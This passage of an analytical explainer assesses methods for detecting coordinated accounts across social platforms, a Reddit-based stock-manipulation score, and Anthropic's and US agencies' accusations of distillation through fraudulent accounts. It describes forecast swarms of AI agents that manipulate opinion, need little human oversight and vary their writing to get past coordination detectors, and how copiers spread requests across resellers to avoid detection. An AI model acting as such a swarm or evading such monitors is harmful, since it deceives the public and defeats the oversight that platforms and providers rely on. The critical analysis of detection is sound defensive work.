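| | Accounts | Posts | Accounts flagged |
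|---|---|---|---|
| X | 178,379 | 6.0 million | 764 |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 4.3 million | 233 |
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 25 |

The link test excluded accounts that had posted fewer than ten different links. It also ignored the most widely shared links and any that appeared fewer than five times. The program then compared accounts within and across platforms, and flagged an account only if it was very similar to others and well connected. It measured connection by eigenvector centrality, a score that rises when an account's neighbours have high scores themselves.

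The researchers raised the two cut-offs step by step and tracked the density of the loosest cluster, meaning the share of possible connections between its accounts that exist. Ten accounts with 40 of their 45 possible connections, for example, have a density of 0.89. The researchers assumed that real teams form tight clusters, so they set the cut-offs around the point where the density shifted.

A separate text test worked only within each platform. It used a language model to turn each post into numbers that represent its meaning, then compared posts written within a day of each other. It linked accounts whose average similarity was at least 0.95 and flagged the 0.5% of accounts with the highest centrality.

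Most of the flagged accounts on X and Telegram came from comparing platforms. Within X, the link test flagged 19 accounts and the text test 221, so at least 524 of the 764 must have been flagged because they shared links with accounts on other platforms. On Telegram, the same subtraction gives at least 143 of 233. Flagging more accounts does not necessarily improve detection, and Cinus and colleagues warn that combining platforms with different typical levels of similarity may bias the results towards some of them.

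Coordinated accounts made up about 1% of the Telegram channels but posted more than 2,000 links to Russian state-affiliated media sites, nearly half of all such links. None of these accounts had a connection to a media organisation. The researchers treat this as potential foreign interference. But enthusiasts who get their news from the same Russian video service could produce a similar pattern, and public posts don't reveal who paid for or ran the channels.

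Some of the other clusters look even more like ordinary fans. The 19 accounts on X posted 880 links to Fox News in two months, less than one a day per account. Many had similar profiles that mentioned religious and conservative principles. People with the same politics who read the same website would fit that description.

The text test flagged 16 accounts on Facebook, nearly two thirds of all the accounts flagged there. All 16 belonged to the network of The Young Turks, a left-leaning news outlet, and the researchers found almost nothing misleading or inflammatory in their posts. A news company that puts the same story on several of its own pages is coordinating without hiding anything.

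The study used strict cut-offs to separate coordination from fandom but did not test them against a list of proven campaigns. A rule that flags the top 0.5% will flag someone in almost any network, even an honest one. Cinus and colleagues call for statistical models that could test whether such patterns are artefacts of the data. The platforms could do better by checking login addresses and phone numbers, which outsiders don't see.

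### When every account writes differently

Tests that compare text work best when an operator pastes the same message into many accounts, but a language model can write a new version for each one. For example, "The ballots arrived late in three counties" and "Three counties received their ballots after the deadline" each have five main words and share three, so a simple word count gives them a similarity of 0.6. A program that compares meanings would score them higher, but perhaps not above a cut-off of 0.95. Lowering the cut-off would catch more rewritten messages, but it would also flag many posts by honest people discussing the same late ballots.

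Even if a campaign varies its wording, it still has to link to any website it wants readers to visit, and its accounts still have creation dates, payment details and login addresses. The link test may therefore be more reliable than the text test.

Researchers have found AI material in suspicious networks. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) describes a network on X that promoted mock and duplicated websites, partly with AI-generated images. Cinus and colleagues used a program to detect AI-written text in posts from flagged and ordinary accounts. Flagged accounts posted more of it than ordinary ones on Telegram, less on Facebook and about the same amount on X. AI-written text was uncommon overall. These results don't show whether software runs the accounts.

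In a test sample, 87–97% of the detector's flags were correct, but that figure depends on how much of the sample was AI-written. If half the sample was AI-written, and the detector caught half of that text with 95% of its flags correct, it would have wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the human posts. At the same rates, about 28% of its flags would be correct on a platform where only 2% of posts are AI-written.

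In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues look ahead to malicious swarms, which they define as sets of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

The article's evidence covers separate parts of this picture. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and AI-made fakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is aimed at the software that gathers training data for AI models.

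In the complete swarm that Schroeder and colleagues forecast, one operator could run thousands of personas, whose varied language and posting times could get past detectors that look for suspicious similarity. They call the harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms reward and moderate content. The best measurement they cite of a past campaign is a reason for caution about the effects. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which humans ran, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held that operation back, which is plausible, though cheaper posts don't guarantee more readers.

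They recommend constant monitoring for improbable coordination, with public audits, and would judge whether accounts are independent instead of whether their posts are true. They concede that real grassroots movements also come in bursts, and that attackers could train agents to imitate them. Platforms also have little incentive to look for fake accounts, which raise the activity figures that attract advertisers.

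### Linking posts to share prices

Social media posts can also support market manipulation, when people talk up a share they own and sell it to those who believe them. Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, proposes a daily risk score for each stock that combines posts on the discussion site Reddit with market data:

A weighted score for detecting coordinated manipulation adds 0.25 times the number of posts, 0.15 times positive tone, and 0.20 times each of bot-like posting, near-identical posts, and unusual price or volume.

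Each ingredient runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more raises an alert.

The ingredient that measures near-identical posts is the share of pairs of posts with a word similarity above 0.8. A day with 200 posts has 19,900 pairs. If a campaign wrote 20 of those posts from one template, only 190 pairs would match, or about 1%. If it wrote 100 of them, about 25% would match. Before scaling, the measure stays close to zero unless a campaign writes a large share of the day's posts.

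Historical Reddit data was no longer available, so Neela generated artificial data for the four social inputs, which make up 80% of the score's weight. Only the prices and volumes are real. She based the artificial data on published descriptions of the 2021 share-buying crazes, so a high score on those days partly reflects what she put in.

The test set has 33 labelled days from eight stocks. Three days are labelled as manipulation (BlackBerry and GameStop in January 2021, and AMC that June) and 30 as normal. The labels are based partly on press investigations and opinion in online communities. Neela also chose the weights and the alert level knowing how the GameStop episode had unfolded.

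| Test | Alert level | Manipulation days caught | Normal days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Historical | 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Logged predictions | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

Neela attributes the difference between the first and last rows to a different scoring window and set-up. The paper also gives inconsistent scores for its main example, GameStop. It reports that the score passed 0.55 on four January days, the first about 22 days before the peak, but also that the score never rose above 0.45 that month. The claim of an early warning depends on which figure is right.

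Even a consistent result would prove little with so few cases. A detector that catches three events out of three could have a true catch rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. A detector that flags none of 30 normal days could still have a false positive rate of 9.5%, which would mean about 190 false alerts a year across eight stocks. Neela calls the results a proof of concept and says that setting the alert level properly would take at least 100 labelled events.

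Even with better data, posts that coincide with a jump in a share's price may be a reaction to it. Trading records would help more than a combined score. If the owners of linked accounts bought a stock just before praising it and sold as the price rose, that would point to a scheme. But an investigator would have to match usernames with brokerage customers, which neither Reddit posts nor public prices allow.

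### Customers who copy a model

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids customers from training competing models this way without permission and doesn't sell Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

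The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach unaided. As with Smith's songs, no single account had to look unusual. Anthropic says it noticed hundreds of accounts sending large numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

Spreading repeated prompts over hundreds of accounts is more suspicious than repeating them. A firm that sells a data-analysis app may send Claude the same instructions for every customer, but it would have little reason to use hundreds of accounts.

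Linking a group of accounts to a particular company is harder. Anthropic says the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of other customers. A shared payment method may therefore identify only the reseller. Anthropic says it looked beyond the resellers by matching request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

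For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shift is weaker evidence of copying, since ordinary customers also switch quickly to a better model.

Anthropic reports that industry partners saw the same actors on their own systems "in some cases", but doesn't identify the partners or cases. Other companies made similar accusations that month. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes a memo in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had disguised the source of their requests. The legal publication Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

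These reports come from separate records, so they are better corroboration than a second chart from Anthropic would be. They aren't fully independent, because Anthropic shares technical clues with other AI companies. All three also compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also says its findings strengthen the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba's Qwen lab. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators the campaign involved 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June.

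### The agencies' advisory

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions used far more than one person would need. Because the accused companies spread their requests over many providers, the agencies also recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers. This cross-market detection resembles the alerts that bookmakers send each other.

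The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copied material is worth less. This is riskier, because an honest customer flagged by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing it.

Suppose a service has one million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a screen that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones. If the service altered its answers to every flagged account, 31% of the accounts affected would be honest. With ten million accounts and the same number of fraudulent ones, the share would be 82%. A company could limit the damage by having a person review each case first, as Sportradar does with its alerts.

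### What the accused say and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Neither ministry addressed the fraudulent accounts in its quoted reply, and they are a separate matter from whether distillation is normal.

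| Claim | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers train models on American models' answers | Published papers that describe it |
| The named companies used fraudulent accounts | Almost nothing, because the AI companies hold the records |
| The copied answers went into particular models | Release dates, and the behaviour of models anyone can download |
| Distillation is the core of Chinese AI development | Published methods, but not private training data |

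The papers settle only the claim in the top row. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. Papers from Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan describe using OpenAI's models to prepare training material. None of this shows that anyone opened fake accounts. But it suggests that a few thousand well-chosen answers can be useful, so DeepSeek's small share of Anthropic's total doesn't mean it gained little.

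A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. AsiaOne also reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to copy American models.

Release dates are a simple check on claims that one AI model was built from another, but they don't clearly support either side in the dispute over Kimi K3. In July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that he had offered no evidence. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1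 July and K3 on 15 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic announced the general release of Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before K3 came out. Developers can also add copied answers late in training, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed to build the whole model in that time.

The advisory has a similar problem with its dates. It says DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later published updated versions of both R1 and V3, so the agencies may be right that DeepSeek copied the models but wrong about when. They could clear this up by saying which version each set of copied answers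 helped to train.
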